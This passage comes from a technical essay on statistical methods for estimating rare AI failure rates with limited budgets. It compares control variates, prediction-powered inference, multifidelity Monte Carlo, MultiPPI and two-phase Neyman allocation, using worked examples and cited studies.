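| 20% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 45% | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.94 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.99 | 99 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 cases contains about 1.6 true flags and 20 false ones. The number of false flags varies by four or five between samples by chance, so five extra flags are very weak evidence that a sample contains too many failures. But when 20% of tasks fail, nearly all extra flags come from extra failures.

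On the $100,000 budget, the correction reduces the relative standard error from 71% to about 69%. Running 20,000 probes costs $2,000 and, with the best λ, adds as much precision as about 110 additional expensive runs, which would cost $5,500. But the evaluator still can't tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

About 79% of the remaining variance comes from flagged cases, because the evaluator doesn't know which of them are real failures. The other 21% comes from failures the probe misses. So false alarms limit the correction, just as they limit precision. A probe that caught every failure but kept the 1% false-alarm rate would remove only 9% of the original variance. One with no false alarms would remove 80%, even if it still missed a fifth of failures.

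If false alarms are concentrated in certain kinds of task, the evaluator can ignore the probe on those tasks. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) propose using predictions only where they are informative. In their example, as the outcome increases, predictions rise over half of its range and fall over the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gains nothing, but using only the predictions from the first half reduces the variance.

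In an AI evaluation, the uninformative region might be security tasks, where harmless commands often look dangerous. If these tasks produced 90% of the hypothetical probe's false alarms but only 10% of the true failures, ignoring flags on them would lower sensitivity from 80% to 72% and raise precision from 7.4% to 42%. The share of variance removed would rise from 6% to about 30%. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator applies the same rule to the paired and probe-only cases and chooses it without looking at the outcomes used in the estimate. Failures found in expensive runs on security tasks still count toward the failure rate.

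### Choosing the coefficient with few failures

The best λ depends on how often flagged cases fail, which the evaluator has to learn from expensive runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same labels to estimate both λ and the failure rate. They write that their intervals "always improve" on those from labels alone, but this is guaranteed only in the limit of many labels.

Mani and colleagues worked out the exact variance for a finite number of labels, assuming unlimited cheap predictions. They study cross-fitting, which estimates λ on one half of the paired runs, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The correlation lowers the variance, and errors in estimating the covariance raise it. If the errors raise it more than the correlation lowers it, the evaluator would do better to ignore the probe.

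For normally distributed scores, cross-fitting helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2). This rule greatly underestimates the number of paired runs needed when failures are rare, because each outcome is yes or no and almost all are "no". For the hypothetical probe, which has a correlation of 0.24 with rare failures, the rule gives a break-even point of about 40 paired runs. The exact formula gives about 2,700, which is more than the budget allows. With 2,000 paired runs, the tuned estimate's variance is about 2% higher than that of counting. When 20% of tasks fail, the break-even point is only about 15 paired runs.

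The covariance depends on the number of flagged failures. Half of 2,700 paired runs contain about one flagged failure on average, so the estimate of λ is often zero and sometimes two or three times its best value.

An evaluator who estimates λ from all the paired runs, without splitting them, gets a slightly biased estimate. By Mani and colleagues' formula, the estimate from 2,000 runs of the rare-failure model is about 4% too low on average, which hardly matters beside a standard error of 70%. The reported uncertainty is a bigger concern. Mani and colleagues show that a common way of calculating it always gives a smaller figure than the one for counting, even when the true error is larger, so a narrower interval from standard software doesn't show that the probe helped. In their test on protein-structure data, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the resulting interval contained the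 true value only 87% of the time.

Fixing λ before the main study is safer. Because the variance is a parabola in λ, any fixed value between zero and twice the best value, λ*, gives a lower variance than counting if the evaluator has enough probes. For rare failures, λ* is almost equal to precision, which the pilot that over-sampled flagged cases measured reasonably well. If the pilot's figure is off by one standard error, the evaluator loses only about an eighth of the gain. The cases used to choose λ should be separate from the paired runs used in the estimate.

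No choice of λ makes up for a lack of failures in the paired runs, though. If there are none, the corrected estimate will be close to zero and can be negative.

### Savings in practice

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) believed they were the first to use control variates to evaluate language systems, in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They collected 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. Their cheap measurements were automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by how many words it shares with a reference answer. Control variates reduced the cost of human judgments by 7–13%.

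On one question-answering system, a version of ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.31 with human judgment. Halving the cost would have required a correlation of at least 0.71, even with perfectly consistent raters. The metric gave low scores to correct answers worded differently from the reference. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5.

Disagreement among the human raters also limited the savings. If σ² is the variance of the true scores across texts and τ² is the variance of different people's ratings of the same text, the corrected estimate has a variance of

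(1/n) × { σ²(1 − ρ²) + τ² }

where ρ is now the correlation with the average human rating. The metric can't reduce τ². If the two variances are equal, even a perfect metric can only halve the number of judgments. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that perfectly consistent raters would have raised the savings to between 30% and 41% with the same metrics. Asking people to correct a summary instead of rating it reduced the disagreement, relative to the differences between texts, by a factor of about three.

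Reviewers judging harmful behavior might disagree about whether the model had permission to delete a file. Defining failure more clearly could then reduce the number of expensive runs needed by more than a better probe would.

Language models have replaced word overlap as the usual cheap grader, but the savings are still modest. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. Off-the-shelf graders saved up to 12.2% of the human labels. Training the graders on existing human judgments of other models raised the saving to as much as 24.8%. The researchers could predict the saving from ρ², which takes only a few human labels to estimate.

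Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to robot experiments, using a cheaper environment instead of a cheaper grader. Their method, SureSim, combined 60 paired real and simulated trials with additional simulated ones. For the program trained to put a tomato on a plate, 700 additional simulations reduced the average width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an equally narrow interval without simulation. For the second program, tested from four starting positions, it needed over 20% fewer.

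The correlations were 0.72 and 0.59. Squaring them gives predicted savings of 52% and 35%. The actual savings were probably smaller because SureSim keeps λ at 1 and uses confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size, which tend to be wider than the usual approximate ones.

When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and no version of SureSim beat real trials alone. The difference between real and simulated scores then varied more than the real scores did. More simulations wouldn't have helped. Even with all four positions, when the researchers resampled their data to imitate up to 50,000 extra simulations, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. Only more paired trials can reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is about the gap between simulation and reality.

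All of these studies measured common outcomes, such as a preferred answer or a dropped object. With rare failures, a grader of the same quality would save less.

### A limit on what a judge can save

For yes-or-no scores, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the control-variate estimator with the best λ, given n random paired labels and any number of random cheap scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

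They then show that if the judge (the cheap grader) is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half. The evaluator therefore needs at least half as many trusted labels as before, no matter how many cheap scores they collect. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The judge agrees with the trusted label at least half the time.
2. The judge agrees with the trusted label no more often than the model succeeds.

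The first condition excludes judges that are reliably wrong. If a judge always gave the opposite of the right label, the evaluator could reverse its labels and have a perfect judge.

The second condition makes sense for exam questions, where a weaker model may be grading a stronger one. When failures are rare, it also covers judges that most people would call excellent. A model that fails on 1 task in 1,000 succeeds on 99.9% of them, so the theorem applies to any judge that mislabels at least 1 case in 1,000, including the hypothetical probe, which labels 99.0% of cases correctly. A judge that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate but would catch no failures.

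The judge's mistakes are missed failures plus false alarms, and the model's failures are missed failures plus caught ones. The second condition therefore holds exactly when there are at least as many false alarms as caught failures, which means the judge's precision is 50% or lower. For rare failures, the theorem then follows from the earlier approximation, because sensitivity is at most 1 and so the product of sensitivity and precision is also at most 50%.

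The theorem would stop applying to the hypothetical probe only if the probe raised fewer false alarms than it caught failures, which would mean reducing its false-alarm rate from 1% to less than 0.08%. When the model fails on 20% of tasks, the probe has a precision of 95% even with a 1% false-alarm rate, so the theorem doesn't apply and the probe can remove 71% of the variance.

Halving the number of labels is also the best case, and to get close to it, a judge would have to catch every rare failure with only one false alarm for each. When Dorner and colleagues used language models to grade others on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), the potential savings stayed below half except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The savings with GPT-4 also stayed below half on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. Replacing yes-or-no grades with the judge's probability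 for each answer helped consistently, but a similar limit applies to those scores.

The evaluator can save more labels with a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the evaluator needs at least ε/2 times as many labels as before. For a model that fails on 1 task in 1,000, a tenfold reduction in labels would require a judge that errs on no more than 1 case in 5,000. That may be realistic when failure leaves an unambiguous trace, such as a missing file in a system log. It is much less likely when the judge has to decide whether the model described its work honestly.

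The theorem assumes that the labeled cases are a random sample, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who chooses which cases to label. Dorner and colleagues considered one alternative, in which the evaluator divides the questions into groups and corrects each group separately. The theorem then applies within each group that meets its conditions. They tried this using the 57 subjects in MMLU as groups, and the judge rarely saved more than half the labels in any subject. But their baseline also sampled by subject, without a judge, so their figures leave out any benefit from giving some groups more labels than others.

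That benefit can be large when the groups are flagged and unflagged cases. If the hypothetical evaluator gave about a sixth of the expensive runs to flagged cases, which make up 1% of the population, and reweighted the results, the variance would be about 3.5 times lower than with simple counting. The same probe would remove only 6% of the variance if the evaluator chose cases at random.

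## Dividing a budget among several levels of realism

There are usually measurements that cost more than a ten-cent probe but less than a $50 sandbox run. For example, an evaluator might give the model simulated tools, with another language model writing the tools' responses, for about $1 a run. The evaluator then has to decide how many runs of each kind to buy and which kinds to run on the same cases.

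### Multifidelity Monte Carlo

Engineers often use a method called multifidelity Monte Carlo, which Peherstorfer and colleagues describe in their survey. The evaluator draws one long random list of cases, then runs the chat probe on the first m₂ of them, the simulated tools on the first m₁ and the sandbox on the first m₀, where m₀ is the smallest number and m₂ the largest. Every sandbox case therefore also has a simulated run and a chat probe. The estimated failure rate is

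estimate = Ȳ(m₀) + α₁ × { S̄(m₁) − S̄(m₀) } + α₂ × { C̄(m₂) − C̄(m₁) }

Here Ȳ, S̄ and C̄ are the shares of failures in the sandbox, with simulated tools and in chat, and the number in parentheses is the number of cases in each average. With both weights set to 1, the estimate is a telescoping sum of the chat average, the average gap from chat to simulation, and the average gap from simulation to sandbox. As with a single probe, the estimate is unbiased even if the chat and simulation results predict sandbox failures poorly.

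Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations of the simulated and chat results with the sandbox results, and let σ² be the variance of a single sandbox result. The best weight for each cheap level is its correlation times the ratio of the sandbox's standard deviation to its own. With those weights, the variance of the estimate simplifies to

σ² × { (1 − ρ₁²)/m₀ + (ρ₁² − ρ₂²)/m₁ + ρ₂²/m₂ }

More sandbox runs reduce the part of the variance that the simulation can't explain, more simulated runs reduce the part that the simulation explains but chat doesn't, and more chat probes reduce the rest. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the number of runs at each level is proportional to the square root of its numerator divided by its cost. If c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the three costs per run, that gives

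m₁/m₀ = √{ c₀(ρ₁² − ρ₂²) / (c₁(1 − ρ₁²)) } and m₂/m₀ = √{ c₀ρ₂² / (c₂(1 − ρ₁²)) }

The solution is valid only if correlations with the sandbox fall from one level to the next and costs fall fast enough that the formulas assign more runs to each cheaper level. For the chat probe, the cost condition is c₁/c₂ > (ρ₁² − ρ₂²)/ρ₂². Qian, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data*, state the general idea loosely, saying that a model's cost must be low enough to justify its low correlation.

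Suppose the simulated tools have a correlation of 0.9 with the sandbox and the chat probe has a correlation of 0.6. The simulation costs ten times as much as the chat probe and the condition requires only 1.25 times, so the order is fine. The best way to spend $100,000 is then:

| Level | Cost per run | Runs | Spending | Share of remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | $50 | 1,563 | $78,200 | 78% |
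| Simulated tools | $1 | 17,000 | $17,000 | 17% |
| Chat probe | $0.10 | 48,100 | $4,800 | 5% |

At the optimum, each level's share of the budget equals its share of the remaining variance. If a level's share of the variance were larger than its share of the budget, moving money to it would reduce the total variance.

Peherstorfer and colleagues also give the variance relative to spending the whole budget on the expensive measurement:

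{ √(1 − ρ₁²) + √((c₁/c₀)(ρ₁² − ρ₂²)) + √((c₂/c₀)ρ₂²) }²

In the example, this is (0.436 + 0.095 + 0.027)², or about 31%.

### The ceiling set by the best cheap level

Without the chat probe, the variance would be about 32% of the variance of direct sampling, so the 48,000 chat probes barely reduce it. In this design, the chat probe only helps estimate the average simulated result, which 17,000 simulated runs already measure well. It can't reduce the uncertainty about the gap between simulation and sandbox, which makes up most of the variance.

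*A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a given number of expensive runs, multifidelity Monte Carlo can never remove more than a fraction ρ₁² of the variance, where ρ₁ is the correlation between the best cheap level and the expensive one. Adding cheap levels or cheap runs doesn't raise this limit. If the correlation is 0.9, at least 19% of the variance remains, even with unlimited simulated runs and chat probes.

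Improving the simulation is therefore better than adding a weaker probe beneath it. Raising the simulation's correlation from 0.9 to 0.95 would cut the variance from 32% to 20% of the variance of direct sampling, without a chat probe.

A weak extra level can make the estimate worse, because the evaluator has to spend money running it on every simulated case before it provides any new information. In this example, the chat probe needs a correlation of at least 0.52 with the sandbox to improve the estimate on the same budget, so its correlation of 0.6 is only just enough. The required correlation is lower for a single cheap level paired directly with the sandbox. If w is that level's cost as a fraction of the sandbox's, the correlation has to exceed 2√w/(1 + w), which is 0.28 for the $1 simulation and 0.09 for the ten-cent probe. Qian and colleagues cite engineering work on a space telescope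 in which models with correlations as low as 0.38 reduced the variance.

### Rare failures and high correlations

Correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 may be realistic for common failures or graded scores, but they are unlikely for rare yes-or-no failures. Because the squared correlation is roughly sensitivity times precision, a correlation of 0.9 would require both to be about 90%. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the simulation could then wrongly report a failure in only about 1 in 10,000 harmless cases. The model's own randomness would also limit the correlation, even if the simulation copied the sandbox perfectly.

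Chaudhuri and Willcox warn that the yes-or-no failures themselves have to correlate, not the raw outputs behind them. If the correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 were between normally distributed grades, and failure meant a grade in the worst 1 in 1,000, the yes-or-no outcomes would have correlations of only about 0.44 and 0.09. Using the simulation alone would then give 92% of the variance of direct sampling, and adding the chat probe would raise this to 93%.

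### Approximate control variates

Multifidelity Monte Carlo belongs to a larger family of estimators, which Gorodetsky and colleagues call approximate control variates. For each less realistic level, these estimators average the same measurement over two different sets of cases and multiply the difference between the averages by a weight. They differ only in which cases go into each average.

The limit on multifidelity Monte Carlo comes from correcting the levels in a chain, where the chat probe corrects the simulation and the simulation corrects the sandbox. Gorodetsky and colleagues avoid this chain by comparing every cheap level directly with the expensive one, so the simulated and chat averages over the sandbox cases both count toward the correction. As the number of cheap runs grows, the share of variance removed approaches R², the share of the variation in sandbox results that the best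 linear combination of all the cheap levels explains.

How much this helps depends on whether the cheap levels make different mistakes. Suppose the chat probe and the simulation have a correlation of only 0.4, perhaps because the chat probe detects some failures that the simulation misses. R² is then 0.88 instead of 0.81, so the minimum remaining variance drops from 19% to 12%. On the $100,000 budget, the variance falls to about 23% of the variance from direct sampling, instead of 31%. But if the correlation is 0.67, the chat probe provides no information about the sandbox beyond what the simulation provides, and R² stays at 0.81.

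Gorodetsky and colleagues find the largest benefits when adding expensive runs is impractical, for example because the existing ones come from an old database. An AI developer might be in this position with a fixed archive of reviewed incidents or sandbox runs, provided the archive is a random sample of the relevant tasks.

### Choosing what to measure together

An evaluator with three levels can run them in seven combinations, from the chat probe alone to all three on the same case. Multifidelity Monte Carlo uses only three of these combinations. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiPPI, which can use all seven. The method sets how many cases to measure with each combination and how to weight the results.

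The inputs are the cost of each combination of measurements and the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. The cost of a combination doesn't have to equal the sum of the costs of its measurements. For instance, several graders can read the transcript of one sandbox run, so the evaluator pays for the run only once.

To keep the estimate unbiased, the weights on the sandbox results have to add up to 1 across the combinations, and the weights on each cheap measurement have to add up to 0. With the best such weights, the variance is the sandbox entry on the diagonal of

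{ Σ n_I × V_I⁻¹ }⁻¹

The sum runs over the combinations I, n_I is the number of cases measured with combination I, and V_I is the part of the covariance matrix that covers the measurements in I. Its inverse is padded with zeros for the measurements not in I. This inverse represents the information in one case, and information from independent cases adds up. With the sandbox alone, the formula reduces to σ²/n.

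MultiPPI minimizes this variance within the budget. Allowing fractional numbers of cases makes this a second-order cone program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software solves reliably, and the evaluator then rounds the numbers down. If there are separate limits, such as one on reviewers' hours and another on computing costs, the problem becomes a semidefinite program, which standard software can also solve.

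The same variance formula appears in earlier engineering work on best linear unbiased estimators. *Asymptotic Analysis of Multilevel Best Linear Unbiased Estimators* (2020) poses the problem of dividing a fixed budget among groups of models. *Multi-output multilevel best linear unbiased estimators via semidefinite programming* (Croci, Willcox and Wright, 2023) develops optimization programs that choose the sample sizes and which low-compute models to use.

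Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that MultiPPI is minimax optimal when the covariance matrix is known, meaning that no other estimator with the same budget, even a biased or nonlinear one, has a smaller worst-case mean squared error over all distributions with that covariance matrix. Another estimator could still do better on a particular distribution, and the researchers note that adding nonlinear functions of the measurements can lower the variance further. MultiPPI picks its cases at random, so the theorem doesn't cover evaluators who use cheap scores to decide which cases get expensive runs.

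They tested MultiPPI on three estimation problems, drawing 250 trusted labels each time and repeating the procedure 500,000 times:

- **Human preferences.** They estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, preferred Claude 2.1 to a version of GPT-4. The cheap graders were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro's correlation with the human labels was no higher than Flash's, so using Pro alone was never the best choice.
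- **Mathematical solutions.** They estimated the share of correct solutions in ProcessBench, a set of worked mathematical problems. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Paying for 500 words also provides the three earlier verdicts for little extra. Longer reasoning raised the correlation with the correct labels but did not generally reduce the grader's bias.
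- **Factual accuracy.** They estimated how often biographies of 524 computer scientists agreed with known facts. The cheap graders were panels of one to three copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, debating for one or two rounds. The trusted label was a majority vote of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The budget for cheap grading ranged from zero to the price of querying the most expensive grader 2,000 times. At every budget, MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error than prediction-powered inference with any single grader or with all the graders together. It behaved like prediction-powered inference with one cheap grader when the budget was small, and increasingly queried all the graders on the same cases as the budget grew.

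The theory predicts this pattern. When the budget for cheap measurements is very small, MultiPPI spends all of it on the combination with the highest squared correlation per dollar. In the sandbox example, that is the chat probe, with a squared correlation of 0.36 for ten cents, rather than the simulation, with 0.81 for a dollar. The simulation becomes worthwhile only once the evaluator can afford many runs of it.

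All three experiments measured common outcomes, so 250 labels included many examples of each. With only 10 labels, MultiPPI still had the smallest error, but every method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

### Estimating the covariances

All of these methods need variances and correlations that the evaluator doesn't know. Researchers typically estimate them from a pilot, then ignore both the budget spent on the pilot and the errors in its estimates, as Dixon, Gorodetsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation*.

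*Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Coons, Jivani and Huan, 2025) divides the extra variance caused by a pilot study into two parts. Accuracy loss comes from choosing weights and sample sizes with inaccurate covariances, and it tends to shrink as the pilot grows. Cost loss comes from having less of the budget left for the main study, and it grows with the pilot. Very small pilots also make estimates look more precise than they are. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted variance could be orders of magnitude below the true variance.

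With rare failures, even a large pilot can give absurd results. Suppose the sandbox failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the simulation has a sensitivity and a precision of 50%, so the true correlation is about 0.5. The evaluator runs both on 1,000 random tasks, which costs $51,000, just over half the budget. The possible results are:

| Result of the pilot | Chance | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
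| No failures in the sandbox, the simulation or both | 51% | Undefined |
| The same tasks fail in both | 14% | 1 |
| Both have failures, but on different tasks | 9% | About 0 |
| Some failures match and others don't | 25% | In between |

If the estimated correlation is 1, the formula divides by zero, which implies using as few sandbox runs as possible. Suppose the evaluator splits the remaining $49,000 between 100 new sandbox runs and about 44,000 simulated ones, with a weight of 1. The true variance is then about ten times what it would be if the same money went only to sandbox runs, and more than 400 times the variance predicted from the pilot. If the estimated correlation is 0, the formula gives no simulated runs.

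MultiPPI's guarantee for estimated covariances is of little use here. Cowen-Breen and colleagues bound the extra error in terms of the total error in the covariance matrix, but the bound requires that total error to be less than half the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue can't exceed the variance of the rarest outcome, which is about 0.001 for the sandbox failure. Just getting the typical error in that one variance below 0.0005 takes about 4,000 random sandbox runs, which cost $200,000.

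Adaptive methods try to stop the pilot at the right time. Coons and colleagues keep a probability distribution over possible covariance matrices and stop when further pilot runs are likely to reduce the precision of the final estimate. Dixon and colleagues decide when to stop by estimating the final error as the pilot grows. Both methods could work well for graded scores, but when failures are rare, a pilot with no failures provides almost no information about when to stop. Coons and colleagues also model the pilot's estimates with a Wishart distribution, which describes covariances computed from normal data and fits poorly when the data are mostly 0s with an occasional 1.

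The evaluator might instead estimate covariances from related evaluations. In *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, Coons, Jivani and Huan (2026) fit a model that predicts a new engineering design's covariances from pilots on other designs. A developer could similarly use pilots on earlier models. Dixon and colleagues show that an independent pilot doesn't bias the estimate, so an outdated correlation would only make the allocation less efficient.

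Reusing the pilot's cases in the main estimate saves money but can introduce bias. Cowen-Breen and colleagues reused theirs, and in the biography experiment the 95% intervals contained the true value about one percentage point less often than they should have at large budgets. This happened because the number of labels stayed fixed while the number of cheap measurements grew.

### A safe fallback

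Fortunately, the best split of the budget doesn't depend very sharply on the correlation. Suppose the evaluator skips the formula and always spends a tenth of the budget on simulated runs, which pays for about 5.6 of them per sandbox run. With the correct weight, the variance relative to direct sampling would be:

| True correlation | Best use of simulation | Fixed tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
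| 0.9 | 32% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 103% |
| 0 | 100% (no simulated runs) | 111% |

The fixed split gives most of the benefit when the simulation is good and raises the variance by at most 11% when it is useless. If an evaluator used half the budget on a pilot and then discarded its runs, the variance would be twice that of direct sampling with the full budget.

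The choice of weight matters more than how the budget is split. Coons and colleagues mention that some researchers avoid needing the covariances by fixing the weights at values they know to be suboptimal. A weight that is too low is safer than one that is too high. With plenty of cheap runs, half the best weight still gives three quarters of the possible reduction in variance, while three times the best weight increases the variance by three times the amount the best weight would have removed.

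The best weight for a rare failure is close to the cheap level's precision, so a reasonable choice would be half the precision measured in a separate sample of flagged cases. If that sample contains only one or two failures, the evaluator should set the weight to zero and count sandbox failures directly.

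## Using cheap scores to choose which cases get expensive runs

The methods so far choose cases for the expensive runs mostly at random, so when failures are rare, nearly all of those runs show harmless behavior. The alternative is to run the cheap probe first and use its results to choose which cases get an expensive run. The pilot that over-sampled flagged cases already did this, but its even split of runs between flagged and unflagged cases was arbitrary. Survey statisticians call this design two-phase sampling and have a formula for the best split.

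### The best split

Suppose the evaluator divides the probed cases into groups. Group h contains a share W_h of all cases, and a share p_h of its cases are failures. The standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome within the group is S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)). If the group gets n_h expensive runs, chosen at random within it, the estimated failure rate is

estimate = Σ W_h × (failures found in group h) / n_h

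With enough probes to make the shares W_h practically exact, its variance is

Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

One more run in group h lowers the variance by about W_h² S_h² / n_h². If that figure were higher in one group than in another, moving a run there would help. At the best allocation it is therefore equal in every group, which means that

n_h ∝ W_h × S_h

This is Neyman allocation, which gives more runs to large groups and to groups whose outcomes are hard to predict. With n runs in total, the variance of the estimate is (Σ W_h S_h)² / n.

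The hypothetical evaluator could spend $10,000 of the $100,000 on 100,000 probes and the rest on 1,800 expensive runs. On average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases probed | 1,079 | 98,921 |
| Share that are failures | 7.4% | 0.02% |
| W_h × S_h | 0.0028 | 0.0141 |
| Expensive runs | 301 | 1,499 |
| Share of cases that get a run | 28% | 1.5% |
| Cases that each run represents | 3.6 | 66 |
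| Failures found | 22 | 0.3 |

The relative standard error is about 40%, compared with 71% for spending the whole budget on random expensive runs. Random runs would need a budget of about $314,000 to reach 40%.

Most such studies will underestimate the failure rate, though. In 74% of them, the 1,499 unflagged cases will include no failure, and the estimate will be around 0.08%, because it counts only the kind of failure that the probe catches. In another 22%, the unflagged cases will include exactly one failure, which represents 66 cases and raises the estimate to around 0.15%. The unflagged group accounts for 83% of the variance. Even if an evaluator finds no missed failures, the rule of three implies that up to 0.2% of the unflagged cases could still be failures, which is twice the true failure rate of the whole population.

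### Missed failures set the limit

For rare failures, the benefit depends almost entirely on the probe's sensitivity s and its false-alarm rate r. Compared with the same number of random expensive runs, Neyman allocation divides the variance by

1 / { √(s × r) + √((1 − s)(1 − r)) }²

The flagged cases contribute the term √(s × r), and the unflagged cases contribute the other term. For the hypothetical probe, the sum in braces is 0.089 + 0.445, so the variance falls by a factor of 3.5. Removing every false alarm would raise this factor only to 1/(1 − s), which is 5 at a sensitivity of 80%. Raising it further would require a probe that misses fewer failures.

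The failure rate itself doesn't appear in the formula. The control-variate correction, by contrast, gets weaker as failures become rarer. This table gives the number of random expensive runs that each expensive run is worth at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, if probes are plentiful:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Random cases, best correction | Neyman allocation | Neyman allocation without false alarms |
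|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1.02 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 1% | 1.06 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 95% | 1% | 1.09 | 9.8 | 20 |

False alarms limited the control variate because the evaluator couldn't tell which flags were real. In two-phase sampling, the evaluator does expensive runs on a large share of the flagged cases and learns which of those are real. Running a false alarm wastes $50 but doesn't distort the estimate.

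An evaluator should therefore tune the probe differently for Neyman allocation than for use as a control variate. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the hypothetical probe's sensitivity to 95% and its false-alarm rate to 5%. Its precision would drop from 7.4% to 1.9%, making it even less useful as a control variate. But with Neyman allocation, each expensive run would be as informative as 5.3 runs on randomly chosen cases, up from 3.5.

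Nearly all of the gain comes from sampling the flagged cases at a higher rate. If each group got runs in proportion to its size, the variance would fall by only 6%, exactly as much as with the best control variate.

A factor of 3.5 is still not enough for much rarer failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the 301 runs on flagged cases would produce 0.25 failures on average, and the relative standard error would be about 400%.

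### Allocating runs with uncertain error rates

The formula needs the spread within each group, which the evaluator has to guess. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that Neyman allocation based on bad guesses can give less precise estimates than choosing cases at random. They estimated an image classifier's accuracy on a range of tasks, dividing the images into ten groups by the classifier's predicted chance of being right. The best designs cut the error variance about tenfold on one set of images and not at all on another. On a third, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the images the classifier seemed almost certain to get right, where mistakes were more common than predicted.

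The equivalent mistake in a safety evaluation would be to assume that every case the probe doesn't flag is safe. Most pilot studies of the size described earlier would estimate the hypothetical probe's sensitivity at 100%. Suppose the evaluator believes this estimate, does expensive runs on all 1,079 flagged cases, and spot-checks only 100 of the others. The relative standard error is then 141%, twice that of simply counting failures. The evaluator probably won't notice, because in 98% of such studies the spot checks will turn up no missed failures, and the estimated rate will be near 0.08% with a small apparent error.

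Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that the predicted chances match the actual frequencies. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but proportional allocation loses almost all the benefit when failures are rare. A rough guess at the sensitivity is good enough, unless it is dangerously close to 100%. If the evaluator guesses 50%, the formula gives 9% of the runs to flagged cases. If the guess is 95%, they get 30%. Either guess gives a relative standard error of 41% or 42%, barely worse than the best possible 40%.

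When the probe gives graded scores, the evaluator can also split the unflagged group. Suppose half of the missed failures have scores just below the threshold, in a band that contains 5% of all cases. Treating that band as a third group would lower the relative standard error from 40% to 35%.

### A separate probability for each case

Taken further, this idea gives every case its own chance of an expensive run. Let G be the cheap score for a case x and H the result that an expensive run would give. The evaluator does the expensive run with probability π(x), and ξ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, average the following quantity over all the probed cases:

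G + (H − G) × ξ / π(x)

The average of ξ is π(x), so the correction averages H − G and the estimate is unbiased, no matter how poor the cheap scores are. The only requirement is that π(x) is above zero for every case. If G is set to zero, the formula divides each failure found by its probability of selection.

The best π(x) is proportional to the square root of the cheap score's expected squared error on that case, with π(x) capped at 1. If G is a well-calibrated probability of failure, its expected squared error is G(1 − G), which is close to G when failures are rare. A case that is 100 times as likely to fail should therefore get about 10 times the chance of an expensive run. Sampling in direct proportion to risk would leave too few runs for the cases that look safe, and any failure found among them would have a very large weight.

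Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out how many cases to probe, given the prices of a probe and an expensive run. The hypothetical evaluator would probe about 29,000 cases instead of 100,000, then do an expensive run on every flagged case and about 1 in 18 of the others. This lowers the relative standard error only from 40% to 39%, so the evaluator needn't worry much about the number of probes.

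They tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model, and the trusted rating was the majority vote of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash. They took the settings for π(x) from comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that trusted ratings alone would have needed.

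Sending a fixed, well-chosen share of cases to the trusted rater at random achieved most of that saving. Choosing cases by the small model's estimated uncertainty added little, because that uncertainty varied little from question to question. It helped much more on a subset containing only the quarter of questions with the highest uncertainty and the quarter with the lowest. A policy based on the cheap rater's true errors would often have done far better still, so the main difficulty is predicting where that rater is wrong.

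Without data on related models, choosing the settings required labeling 200 examples first, and the savings were smaller. For rare failures, this initial labeling has the same problem as a random pilot.

### Daily measurements at Pinterest

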